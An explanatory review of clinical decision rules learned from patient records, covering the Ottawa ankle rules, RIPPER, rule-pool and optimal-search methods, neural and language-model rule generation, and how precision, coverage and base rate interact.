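# Clinical decision rules learned from patient records: precision, coverage and the safety case for transparent models

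## Clinical decision rules and the patient tables they are learned from

A clinical decision rule is a short if-then statement that links one or more conditions on a patient's recorded findings to a prediction or a course of action. Doctors use such rules to decide, for example, who needs an X-ray. Research teams can write the rules using statistics and clinical judgement, or an algorithm can find them by searching a table of patient records for combinations of findings that tend to occur with a particular outcome. These rules appeal in medicine largely because a doctor can read them, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

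*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of this kind for heart disease. The rule predicts no heart disease if the patient's heart scan is normal, fluoroscopy colours none of the major vessels, and resting blood pressure is below 127.

Antony and colleagues wrongly print the scan condition as "thalassemia = normal". Thalassemia is an inherited blood disorder, so a doctor following the printed rule would order a blood test. *Heart Disease* (1988), an entry in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, names the column "thal" and lists its possible values as normal, fixed defect and reversible defect. These terms come from scans that follow a tracer into the heart muscle. A reversible defect is an area short of blood during exertion but not at rest; a fixed defect is present in both states, usually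 because of scarring. Fluoroscopy is a moving X-ray, and its column counts the major vessels it colours, from 0 to 3. Blood pressure is measured on admission to hospital, in millimetres of mercury. "Heart disease" means that at least one major vessel has narrowed by more than half its diameter.

Antony and colleagues give a companion rule that predicts heart disease when chest pain type is "asymptomatic", age is over 41 and maximum heart rate is 159 or less. The heart rate condition makes sense because, as Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a low maximum during exercise may point to poor cardiovascular fitness. Absence of chest pain is a stranger sign of heart disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that the disease can occur without it, but how patients came to be in the table may matter more. Every patient's diagnosis came from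 an angiogram, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, and people without chest pain presumably got one only when something else had worried a doctor, so the rule may reflect doctors' referral decisions as much as the disease itself.

### The table, the split and the reader

A rule is learned from a table in which each row is one patient. One column holds the outcome to predict, and each of the others holds one measurement or finding. In the heart-disease table, the outcome is the angiogram result, and the other columns include age, sex, cholesterol and chest pain type.

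A rule filters the rows of the patient table. For example, a rule that predicts no disease might select patients with a normal scan, no coloured vessels and a pressure below 127. The rule looks good if the outcome column shows that nearly all of them are free of disease. The rule covers the patients it selects and gives no answer for anyone else. Researchers usually report a rule's precision, which is how often it is right about the patients it covers, and its coverage, which is the share of all patients it covers.

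A search for a good rule will find one that fits the table at hand, including its chance patterns. Researchers therefore split the rows before the search, find the rule in the training data and check it on the test data. Hong and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, put 80% of patients in the training data and 20% in the test data, and repeat this over ten random shuffles so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split. Even so, a small table leaves few patients for testing. One of their datasets has 80 patients, 13 of whom died, so each test set has 16 patients and, on average, two or three deaths.

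A rule with three conditions is a transparent model because a person can read the whole calculation and follow it by hand. An opaque predictor is too large or too complex for that. Antony and colleagues compare their rules with one such predictor, a random forest, in which many decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no tests) vote on the answer. They allowed up to 500 trees, each up to seven tests deep, so one patient's prediction could take 3,500 comparisons. Each comparison is simple, such as "is resting pressure below 127?", but there are too many for a person to follow.

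People who use opaque predictors often add a post-hoc explanation, in which a second method estimates which measurements drove the output. Padmanabhan and colleagues separate such methods from models that are readable by design, which they liken to the scoring systems doctors already use. But they use "transparency" more broadly, to include the training data and the population it came from. A reader can find a model easy to follow and still know almost nothing about the patients it was learned from.

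### A rule made by researchers: the Ottawa ankle rules

The Ottawa ankle rules, which a Canadian team developed in the early 1990s, are a good example of the older approach. They address a small but very common problem. At the time, nearly everyone who arrived at an emergency department with a hurt ankle got an X-ray, though few had a fracture.

The rules require only an examination by touch and a short walking test. *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department*, a British audit from 2025, restates them as recommending an ankle X-ray only if the patient has bone tenderness in certain places or cannot take four steps. The tenderness must be at the bony knobs on the two sides of the ankle or along the lowest six centimetres of the back edge of the tibia or fibula. The patient must have been unable to take the four steps both just after the injury and in the emergency department. A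 companion rule covers the middle of the foot. The rules give a yes-or-no answer on whether to X-ray, without a probability.

*Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) covers two rounds of testing at two university hospitals. In the first round, of 1,032 adults, the original rules flagged all 121 fractures around the ankle and 48 of 49 in the midfoot. The researchers also checked how consistently physicians interpreted the rules in 116 patients. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for the ankle rule, which is only moderate. They then refined the rules, starting from 20 candidate findings, and tested the new version on 453 more patients, where it flagged all 69 fractures. Only 50 of those were around the ankle, so the confidence interval for the ankle rule's sensitivity (the share of real fractures it flags) still extended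 down to 93%.

*Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995) tested whether introducing the rules at eight Canadian hospitals changed practice. Staff were given a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters, and the trial compared the twelve months before with the twelve months after, covering 12,777 adults. The share of patients sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, and it fell at every hospital. Doctors later found a fracture in 7 of 1,301 followed-up patients who had not had an X-ray, and in 3 of 732 who had. The physician had applied the rules correctly in only one of the seven cases.

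That evidence is strong but has one weakness. Stiell and colleagues had no figures on missed fractures for the earlier year, so they based their finding of no increase on a comparison of patients with and without X-rays within a single year.

Other groups have since tested the rules in many countries. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*, a review from 2003, found a sensitivity of almost 100%. It estimated that where 15% of patients have a fracture, the chance of a fracture after a negative result is below 1.4%. Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, pooled 15 studies of 8,560 adults and found a lower sensitivity of 91%, with individual studies ranging from 59% to 100%. They attribute the drop largely to three of the studies. They also found a specificity of 25%, which means that three in four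 people without a fracture would still go for an X-ray. The specificity is low because the rule's makers cared above all about not missing a broken bone. The spread in sensitivity is harder to dismiss, especially as this rule has been tested far more than nearly any that an algorithm has produced.

### What changes when an algorithm picks the conditions

The Ottawa team refined their rules by recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits patients on whichever finding best separates the fractures from the rest, much as decision-tree algorithms do. The Ottawa method differs from machine learning more in the work around this procedure than in the procedure itself. The Ottawa researchers had physicians assess a fixed list of findings in a standard way, checked how far those physicians agreed, and built the rules around one decision in which one kind of mistake mattered most.

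A learning algorithm usually gets whatever columns the table has. The blood pressure of 127 and the heart rate of 159 came from the search; no cardiologist proposed them as meaningful values. The number of candidate rules also grows. Antony and colleagues had 1,328 for a table of 303 heart patients, more than four per patient, and with that many, some will look good by luck.

Hong and Chen offer a partial remedy. Their method lets a medical expert fix, before the search begins, which groups of columns may appear in a rule and in what order. But in their experiments they only separated numerical columns from categorical ones, which requires no medical knowledge, so their results do not show how much a doctor's input would improve the rules.

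A learned prediction may also have no decision attached to it. The Ottawa rules specify what a doctor should do next, but a prediction of "no heart disease" does not. Antony and colleagues' rule also requires a scan and fluoroscopy, so much of the investigation is over before a doctor can apply it. The rule might spare some patients an angiogram. Whether it should be used this way depends on how harmful it is to miss a narrowed artery, which the table does not record.

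The first question about a learned rule is when a doctor can rely on it for patients who were not in the table. The second is what being able to read the rule adds, compared with a predictor that nobody can read but that may be at least as accurate.

### Three small public datasets

Researchers who design rule-learning algorithms often test them on public tables rather than new hospital records. Hong and Chen use three medical tables that are common in this work. They dropped records with missing values, so some of their tables have fewer patients than the originals.

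| | Heart disease | Hepatitis | Thoracic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Cleveland Clinic Foundation, United States | Unknown | Wroclaw Thoracic Surgery Centre, Poland |
| Year of donation | 1988 | 1988 | 2013 |
| Patients in the original table | 303 | 155 | 470 |
| Patients in Hong and Chen's version | 297 | 80 | 470 |
| Outcome | More than 50% narrowing of a major vessel | Died or lived, with no time limit | Death within one year of surgery |
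| Class balance in Hong and Chen's version | 160 without disease, 137 with | 67 lived, 13 died | 400 survived, 70 died |

The heart-disease table is one of four. In *Heart Disease Databases*, Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues (1988) credit physicians in Budapest, Zurich and Basel, and Robert Detrano, who was responsible for the records from Cleveland and from a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, California. Machine-learning researchers have mostly ignored the other three. They use only 14 of the 76 recorded columns and reduce the outcome, originally a grade from 0 to 4, to disease or no disease. The outcome is a finding at the time of the angiogram, so a rule learned from this table can be used to diagnose heart disease but not to forecast a heart attack. The two classes are nearly even, and predicting "no disease" for every patient would be right 54% of the time.

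Much less is known about the hepatitis patients. *Hepatitis Domain* (1988), the original documentation, lists the source as "unknown" and refers questions to Gail Gong of Carnegie Mellon University, who donated the data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Hepatitis* (1988) entry records the outcome only as DIE or LIVE, with no follow-up period, so a doctor can't tell whether a rule that predicts survival means survival for a month or for ten years. In the full table, 123 of 155 patients lived, so predicting survival for everyone would be 79% accurate. The two early results listed in the documentation, 80% from Gong in 1983 and 83% from a program named Assistant-86 in 1987, are not far above that.

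The thoracic surgery table has the clearest history. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Thoracic Surgery Data* (2013) describes records collected retrospectively from patients who had major lung resections for primary lung cancer in Wroclaw between 2007 and 2011. The outcome is death within a fixed period, and about 15% of the patients died in that time. Some of the table's values still look wrong. One column holds forced vital capacity, the total air a patient can blow out in one breath, and its highest value is 6.3, which is plausible in litres. Another holds the volume blown out in the first second, which cannot exceed the total, yet its highest value is 86.3. Someone probably entered some values as percentages of normal instead of litres. An algorithm can still place a cut-off anywhere in that column, and the resulting rule will look as readable as any other.

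## How an algorithm learns a rule from patient records

Even a small patient table allows far more rules than anyone could check by hand. If each of the 13 columns in the heart-disease table offers ten possible conditions, such as "age over 60", there are 130 conditions, about 8,400 pairs of them and about 358,000 triples. Learning algorithms differ mainly in how they handle this many combinations. Some build a rule one condition at a time and never test most of the combinations. Others collect a large pool of candidate rules and select a few, or search every rule of a fixed length. The newest use a neural network or a language model to help.

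### Building one rule at a time

The classic approach is sequential covering. The algorithm takes a table of patients with known outcomes, builds one rule, removes the patients that rule covers, and starts again on the rest. It ends with a short list of rules and a default answer for everyone else. The best-known version is RIPPER, from Cohen's *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995). According to *RIPPER*, a set of lecture slides from the University of South Florida, the algorithm starts with the rarer outcome, uses two-thirds of the patients to grow a rule, and holds back the other third to prune it.

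Here is an invented table of twelve patients who had an operation.

| Patient | Used for | Age | Smoker | Breathless | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growing | 74 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Growing | 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Growing | 66 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Growing | 52 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Growing | 70 | No | Yes | No |
| 6 | Growing | 68 | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | Growing | 77 | No | No | No |
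| 8 | Growing | 49 | No | No | No |
| 9 | Pruning | 69 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Pruning | 45 | No | Yes | No |
| 11 | Pruning | 58 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12 | Pruning | 71 | No | No | No |

Five of the twelve patients had a complication. Because this is the rarer outcome, RIPPER learns rules that predict it. Three of the eight patients in the growing set had a complication, so a rule with no conditions would have a precision of 38%. RIPPER tests every available condition, and "breathless" does best. The rule then covers five patients, three of whom had a complication, so its precision rises to 60%.

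Precision alone is a poor guide to the next condition. Adding "age 74 or over" would raise the rule's precision to 100%, but the rule would cover only patient 1. RIPPER instead uses information gain, which is the number of complication patients the longer rule still covers multiplied by log₂(new precision ÷ old precision). "Age 74 or over" scores 1 × log₂(1.00 ÷ 0.60), or 0.74. "Age 66 or over" keeps all three complication patients and one patient without a complication, and scores 3 × log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.60), or 0.97. RIPPER adds "age 66 or over" because its score is higher.

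The remaining mistake is patient 5. Adding the condition "smoker" excludes patient 5 but also patient 3, whom the rule had covered correctly. The rule now predicts a complication for breathless smokers aged 66 or over. It covers only two of the growing patients and is correct for both.

RIPPER then tries dropping conditions from the end of the rule and checks each version on the four pruning patients. The full rule covers none of them. Without "smoker", it covers patient 9, who had a complication. With only "breathless" left, it also covers patient 10, who did not. RIPPER therefore drops "smoker" and keeps the other two conditions.

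The finished rule covers five of the twelve patients in the table and is right about four, so its precision is 80% and its coverage is 42%. RIPPER removes those five and reshuffles the other seven into new growing and pruning groups. Of those seven, only patient 11 had a complication. RIPPER's stopping test compares the length of a new rule with the errors it removes, and a rule for one patient is unlikely to pass. All seven get the default answer, "no complication", which is wrong for patient 11.

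A patent specification at the European Patent Office describes a final stage in which the program revises its rules, builds new ones for patients not yet covered, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Cohen found that RIPPER's predecessor, which lacked these additions, was very fast but often made more errors than C4.5rules, which derives its rules from decision trees. RIPPER did as well as C4.5rules or better on 22 of 37 test problems and could still handle hundreds of thousands of records.

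RIPPER's weakness is that it picks each condition for how much it improves the rule at that moment, so it may never test a pair of findings that predict little separately but a lot together. Later rules also have less evidence behind them, because they are learned only from the patients left over from earlier rules.

### Choosing a few rules from a large pool

Each path through a decision tree, from the first question (the root) to a prediction (a leaf), gives a rule when the conditions along it are joined with "and". A few hundred trees yield a large pool of rules, since each tree contributes a handful.

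Antony and colleagues get their pool of candidate rules from gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. They discard any rule whose precision is below a minimum, which they varied between 60% and 95%, and any rule that exceeds a limit of three to five conditions. Their main algorithm then takes the remaining rule that covers the most patients. It deletes every rule that shares more than a set fraction of its patients with the one just taken, and repeats until it has enough rules or the pool is empty. The sets in their experiments had between 3 and 12 rules.

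This is easy to follow, and the user sets every limit in plain units, but the overlap limit applies only to pairs of rules. If the limit is 40%, a new rule could share 40% of its patients with one earlier rule, 40% with another and the last 20% with a third, so it would pass every check and cover nobody new. Antony and colleagues prove only a weak lower bound on how close their algorithm comes to the best possible coverage. With seven rules, a 40% limit and at least two overlapping rules in the pool for each rule chosen, their formula guarantees only 29% of the best achievable coverage, though the algorithm does far better in practice. They also offer a faster version that penalises average overlap instead of forbidding it.

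Interpretable Decision Sets, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2016, also selects rules from a pool, but it scores the whole set at once. The score combines seven measures, including how often the rules are right, how many there are, how long they are and how much they overlap. The aim is to let a doctor read each rule separately, whereas in an ordered list every rule after the first has the unwritten condition "if none of the above applies". The drawback is that someone has to choose seven weights. Antony and colleagues tried values from 1 to 500 for each, and they reasonably object that such weights have no obvious meaning to a user.

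*Interpretable Predictive Modeling for Medical Data Using Boolean Rule-aware Regression* describes a variant for medical tables. It forms combinations of up to three findings, weights each one by regression, and keeps a small set that predicts well. Each rule is readable, but a patient's prediction comes from adding up the weights rather than from any single rule.

All these methods select rules from the pool, so none can combine two conditions that no tree put on the same path. In boosted trees, a leaf in a late tree holds a correction to the running total, which may mean little as a prediction by itself. The precision filter should remove most rules with this problem, at least those that have low precision on the training data.

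Earlier methods built ordered lists of rules from a pool of candidates. Bayesian Rule Lists, from the mid-2010s, treated this choice as a probability problem and considered short lists more likely before seeing the data. CORELS, which came soon after, could prove that no other list built from the same candidates had a better score.

### Searching for the single best rule

Hong and Chen apply this idea of proof to a single rule. Their Optimal Pattern Detection Tree searches a table for the best rule with a fixed number of conditions, normally two. A tree with two levels of questions has four leaves, and the path from the root to each leaf is a rule with two conditions. An ordinary tree has to predict well at every leaf, but Hong and Chen need only one good leaf and discard the rest. They score a leaf by the number of patients who reach it, minus a penalty for each patient the rule gets wrong.

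They find that leaf by mixed-integer programming, a general method for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with numerical ones. The yes-or-no choices include whether the top question uses the cholesterol column and whether patient 17 ends up in the third leaf. The cut-off for cholesterol is a numerical choice. A set of equations keeps the choices consistent by requiring, for example, that each question use exactly one column and that each patient reach exactly one leaf.

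A program called a solver then works through the possibilities. It keeps track of the best score so far and calculates an upper limit on the scores in each group of rules it has not yet examined. If a group's limit is no higher than the best score, the solver can skip that group. Once no group remains, the best rule found is provably optimal, meaning that no other rule of the same form scores higher on those training patients under that scoring formula. Another rule may tie with it, and a different penalty may change which rule scores highest.

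Proof takes time, and the usual way to shorten it is to restrict the search using the column groups, which a medical expert can set in advance. The solver considers only one group of columns at each level of the tree. Groups can overlap, and a level can allow every column. A hospital could, for example, require a blood result at the first level and a symptom at the second. On the medical tables, Hong and Chen used only the split between numerical columns, such as age, and categorical ones, such as chest pain type. On a German table of credit applicants, they also narrowed the groups to the columns that another model had ranked as most important, which cut the time to a proof from 446 seconds to 91. Their results for the heart-disease table are as follows.

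| Columns allowed | Run time in seconds | Best score found | Proved optimal within the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,233 | 31 | No |
| Numerical, then numerical | 1,062 | 26 | No |
| Numerical, then categorical | 947 | 31 | No |
| Categorical, then numerical | 23 | 31 | Yes |
| Categorical, then categorical | 2 | 17 | Yes |

The solver had a limit of ten minutes per run. The run times also include preparation, so only runs under 600 seconds ended with a proof. The 1,233-second search therefore ran out of time, while the 23-second search it is compared with finished.

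A patient has to meet both conditions, so their order doesn't affect which patients the rule covers. The 23-second proof from the restricted run therefore also holds for the "numerical, then categorical" row, although that run never finished. Only a rule with two numerical conditions could still beat 31. Hong and Chen use the same kind of elimination for the thoracic surgery table, where the effect of restriction was even clearer. A restricted search reached a score of 42 in 21 seconds, while the unrestricted search reached only 39 in 924 seconds because the solver had too much to get through.

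The solver spends most of its time proving that no better rule exists. In unrestricted runs on the heart-disease table, it took 904 seconds on average but found its final rule after 42, so someone who wants only a good rule could stop early. The search improves on greedy methods, at least on the training data. Hong and Chen start the solver from a rule found by a greedy tree, and over ten splits of the heart-disease table the average score rose from 16.8 to 29.2.

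The method is limited by the length of the rule and the size of the table. The mathematical problem grows in proportion to the number of patients and columns but roughly doubles with each extra condition, and the time to solve it can grow even faster. Hong and Chen's proofs are for rules with two conditions, one fewer than the heart disease rule in the previous section, and at most a few hundred patients in the medical tables.

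### Translating a rule out of a neural network

A greedy tree and an exact search both work directly on the table's columns. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first train a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the outcome from the table. The transformer represents each patient as a list of between 16 and 128 numbers, each of which can blend many measurements. An ordinary decision tree then finds rules in these numbers. One of its rules for diabetes requires the fifth number to be above 0.44 and the eleventh to be −0.21 or less, which a doctor cannot interpret.

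To translate the rule back into clinical terms, the researchers take the patients who meet it and estimate which original measurements most affect the numbers in it. They base this estimate on how much each number changes when a measurement changes slightly and on the weight the transformer gives each measurement. They keep the five highest-ranked measurements. Then they train a new tree, two levels deep, to predict which training patients meet the original rule, and take the new rule from its best leaf. For diabetes, the new rule was a plasma glucose above 127.5 and a body mass index above 29.8.

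A "translated" rule is a small model that has learned to imitate another model using a few measurements. The term is misleading because the two rules are not equivalent and cover different patients. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues report that the original rules typically covered 5 to 15% of test patients and the translated ones 15 to 40%.

The original and translated rules also perform differently. Performance here is the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For heart disease, the original rules averaged 0.985 and the translated ones 0.717. On the diabetes table used in the example above, performance rose from 0.610 to 0.779 after translation. A hospital can therefore learn very little about one rule from the other's result, and anyone who plans to use the translated rule has to test it as a new model.

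For heart disease, the researchers suggest that the original rule could flag patients while the translated one appears beside it as a readable explanation. That would be risky, because the doctor would be reading a rule that was not used to flag the patient and that often disagrees with the one that was. The original figure of 0.985 also needs caution, as the researchers point out, because the transformer learned from only about 180 patients and a lucky split of the data may have raised the figure.

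The researchers also used test patients to rank the measurements, although they say they kept the test data out of model selection. The ranking did not use those patients' outcomes, so the effect is probably small, but the test is no longer completely separate. Their printed example for heart disease also looks backwards. It predicts disease when maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression (a dip in the heart tracing that suggests the heart muscle is short of blood) is 1.4 or less, but both conditions normally point away from disease. The rule scored 0.73, which a truly reversed rule could not do, so the error is probably in the printed label.

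### Letting a language model write the rule

In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to write the rules. The model bases its first draft on a statistical summary of each column in the training data and on a table that it writes from the column names and a task description. For each column, the table lists an expected link with the outcome, a medical reason, a suggested cut-off and a level of confidence.

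The language model writes a short Python program from this material. The program may be a series of if-then branches or may add up points for each condition that a patient meets. The researchers run it on the training patients and give the language model two samples of mistakes: patients whom the current version gets wrong, and patients whom the previous version got right but the current one gets wrong. The language model proposes a small edit, and the cycle repeats. The researchers record every version that runs, even if it is worse than the last. At the end, they compare all the versions on validation data, a separate set of patients held back for this purpose, and keep the best. The chosen program then runs without the language model.

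In one example, with 3,000 training patients from a critical-care database, the first version of the rule had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 15%, so it predicted the outcome for nearly everyone. Later edits corrected this, and the researchers kept the tenth version. A reviewer can see what changed at each step more easily than with a neural network, where the changes are in the weights.

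The written reasons deserve less trust than the record of changes. Automatic checks confirm that the code has valid syntax and loads, but not that the medical reasoning is right. The language model works partly from column names, so a poor name could mislead it. A column named "thal" might well lead it to write about thalassemia, as happened to the people who wrote the heart-disease rule in the previous section.

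Xu and colleagues compared seven language-model set-ups and found similar overall scores, but the programs made different kinds of mistakes. When predicting depression, the program from GPT-5.5 caught 90% of the cases but correctly cleared only 19% of the people without depression. A hospital that switched language models could therefore end up with a very different rule.

Xu and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the language model is given validation results. They describe a method that withholds them, but in their account of the worked case, validation feedback drives the edits. If the account of the worked case is right, the validation patients helped to shape the rule and are a weaker check on it. The separate test data would still be sound.

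### Where the cut-offs come from

Every method must turn measurements such as age or bilirubin into conditions. In the invented table above, RIPPER used "age 66 or over" because patient 3 was 66. Any cut-off from 53 to 66 would have covered the same people, since no breathless patient was between those ages. RIPPER uses values that occur in the table, while many tree programs take the midpoint between two neighbouring values, which would be 59 here. The two cut-offs would give different answers for a breathless 60-year-old, and the table has no evidence for choosing between them.

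Some algorithms need the cut-offs in advance. Hong and Chen divided each numerical column into ten equal bins for RIPPER and Interpretable Decision Sets but let their own method place a cut-off anywhere. The bins may therefore explain part of any difference between the methods.

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) uses a more cautious procedure to choose the cut-offs for a model that adds up the effects of many one-condition rules. It tries only every fifth percentile of the training patients' values, from the 5th to the 45th for low values and from the 55th to the 95th for high ones. Each cut-off must have at least 20 patients beyond it, and their outcomes must differ from those of a baseline group by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of cut-offs tried. On each side, the procedure keeps the passing cut-off with the largest difference.

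They applied this to patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic liver disease, to distinguish the most advanced stage from the three earlier ones. Of these patients, 35% were at the most advanced stage.

| Measurement | Learned cut-off | Reference range | Share at the advanced stage beyond the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin, mg/dL | 5.94 or more | 0.1–1.2 | 58.1% |
| Albumin, g/dL | 2.97 or less | 3.5–5.0 | 59.5% |
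| Platelets, thousands per microlitre | 137 or less | 150–400 | 68.3% |
| Prothrombin time, seconds | 11.5 or more | 9.4–12.5 | 65.8% |

A reference range describes the values that are usual in healthy people. Everyone in this table already had liver disease, and the algorithm searched for values that separate very advanced disease from less advanced disease. A bilirubin cut-off almost five times the upper limit of normal is therefore unsurprising. A bilirubin of 3 is clearly abnormal but below the cut-off.

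Prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, shows the opposite pattern. Its cut-off of 11.5 seconds lies inside the normal range, so a laboratory would report 12 seconds as normal while the rule would count it as a sign of advanced disease. Both can be right because they serve different purposes, and Zhao and Welsch state that their cut-offs are not diagnostic thresholds. They calculated the shares in the table from the same patient records they used to set the cut-offs, so the shares are likely to be lower for new patients.

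If a doctor tidied up such a rule by moving 11.5 to the edge of the normal range, the rule would cover a different set of patients and would need its own test.

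## Measuring one rule: precision, coverage and the base rate

To measure how good a rule is, researchers sort patients into four groups by whether they meet the rule's conditions and whether they have the predicted outcome. All the usual measures in machine learning and diagnostic test research are calculated from the number of patients in each group.

Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give an example that amounts to a rule with one condition. The rule predicts clinically significant prostate cancer if a man's PSA density is 0.08 or more. PSA density is the blood level of PSA, a protein from the prostate, divided by the volume of the prostate. All 2,162 men in the example had a raised PSA level and a biopsy, and Monaghan and colleagues treat the biopsy result as the correct answer.

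| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered (density 0.08 or more) | 489 | 1,400 | 1,889 |
| Not covered | 10 | 263 | 273 |
| Total | 499 | 1,663 | 2,162 |

Five measures follow from this table.

| Measure | Formula | In this example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Covered patients with the predicted outcome ÷ all covered patients | 489 ÷ 1,889 = 26% | Positive predictive value |
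| Coverage | Covered patients ÷ all patients | 1,889 ÷ 2,162 = 87% | Share who test positive |
| Base rate | Patients with the predicted outcome ÷ all patients | 499 ÷ 2,162 = 23% | Prevalence |
| Sensitivity | Covered patients with the predicted outcome ÷ all patients with that outcome | 489 ÷ 499 = 98% | Recall |
| Specificity | Uncovered patients without the predicted outcome ÷ all patients without it | 263 ÷ 1,663 = 16% | True negative rate |

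Precision and sensitivity are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 489 men with cancer whom the rule covers. Precision divides that number by all the men the rule covers, while sensitivity divides it by all the men with cancer. A doctor can tell on the day whether the rule covers a man, but nobody can tell whether he has cancer until after the biopsy. For this reason Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider predictive values, such as precision, more relevant to clinical work than sensitivity and specificity.

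The rule's sensitivity of 98% is high largely because the rule covers nearly everyone. A covered man's chance of cancer is 26%, only three points above the base rate. The rule is more informative about the men it leaves out, of whom 10 in 273, or 4%, had cancer.

A different cut-off would change all of these measures except the base rate. Monaghan and colleagues give the sensitivity and specificity at two other cut-offs, and we can calculate the rest from those. At 0.15, the rule covers about half the men and its precision rises to about 33%, but its sensitivity falls to 72%. At 0.05, it covers about 98% of them with a precision of about 24%, which is almost the same as having no rule.

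### Names that mislead

Papers on rule learning use several names for precision. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) lists "rule accuracy" and "confidence" as alternatives. Antony and colleagues call it the accuracy of a rule, which is easy to confuse with the accuracy of a model, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. Hong and Chen use the word "precision", but their printed definition divides the number of covered patients by itself, so it would always give 1. Their hepatitis results include counts such as 45 of 46, which show that they meant the share of covered patients for whom the rule is right.

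Doctors usually call the disease the "positive" result, but a rule may predict good health. For a rule that predicts "no heart disease", doctors would call its precision the negative predictive value and its sensitivity the specificity. So if a rule predicts survival with a precision of 90%, a doctor cannot tell from that figure what share of the patients who died had been predicted to survive.

### Why the base rate matters

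Suppose two hospital wards each have 1,000 patients. On each ward, a rule covers 200 patients and is right about 160 of them, so its precision is 80% and its coverage is 20%.

| | Ward A: outcome | Ward A: no outcome | Ward B: outcome | Ward B: no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Not covered | 40 | 760 | 640 | 160 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 800 | 200 |

On ward A, the rule finds 160 of the 200 patients with the outcome, a sensitivity of 80%, and only 5% of the patients it leaves out have the outcome. On ward B, it finds 160 of 800, a sensitivity of 20%, and 80% of the patients it leaves out have the outcome. The rule works well on ward A but is useless on ward B, because picking 200 patients at random would find just as many with the outcome on average. Its precision and coverage are the same on both wards, so a paper that reported only those two measures would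 miss this difference.

The base rate supplies the missing information:

sensitivity = precision × coverage ÷ base rate

Sensitivity equals precision × coverage ÷ base rate, which is 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.20 = 0.80 on ward A and 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.20 on ward B. Specificity also depends on the base rate, since it equals 1 − coverage × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − base rate).

Hong and Chen's thoracic surgery results resemble ward B's. Over ten splits of the table, their rule had an average precision of 85.5% on the test data, with a coverage of 24.7%. In the whole table, 85.1% of patients survived the year, so test patients who met the rule's conditions survived about as often as patients overall. Hong and Chen call the rule's precision reasonable and consider the rule more representative than the narrower rules they compared it with.

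Precision also changes with the base rate when the rule itself stays the same. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, use the example of a liver scan. Of 263 patients with an abnormal scan, 231 had an abnormal liver, a precision of 88%. The base rate in that study was 75%. In a setting where only 25% of patients had an abnormal liver, the precision would fall to 45%. Their formula for this is:

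precision = sensitivity × base rate ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% and 63%. Researchers often make this assumption, although Monaghan and colleagues note that both can shift in practice. If it holds, the scan is no worse in the second setting. An abnormal result there raises the probability by 20 points, from 25% to 45%, compared with 13 points in the original study.

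Altman and Bland also give the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the base rate. It is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which for the scan is 2.4. An abnormal scan therefore multiplies the odds of an abnormal liver by 2.4, whatever the odds were before. In the original study, an abnormal scan raised the odds from 3 to 1 to about 7 to 1. On ward B, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so meeting the rule's conditions does not change the odds.

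Some learning algorithms build the base rate into their search. *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (2026), a paper on chemical reactions, uses a standard score of this type called weighted relative accuracy:

weighted relative accuracy = coverage × (precision − base rate)

The score is 0.12 on ward A and zero on ward B. It is a quick way to spot a rule that adds nothing, but less suitable for choosing between two rules that add something, because that choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

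### Putting a price on errors

Hong and Chen let the user set that harm directly. The score that their solver maximises, which they call the volume-impurity index, is:

index = patients covered − w × errors

The user chooses w, the penalty for each error, before the search. Suppose moving a cut-off lets a rule cover m more patients, and the rule is wrong about k of them. The index changes by m − w × k, so it rises only if the share of errors among the added patients, k/m, is below 1/w.

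With w = 10, adding patients to a rule's coverage raises its score only if fewer than one in ten of them are errors. The same limit applies to the whole rule, because a rule that covers nobody scores zero. To score above zero, a rule needs a precision above 1 − 1/w, which is 90% for w = 10, 80% for w = 5 and 50% for w = 2.

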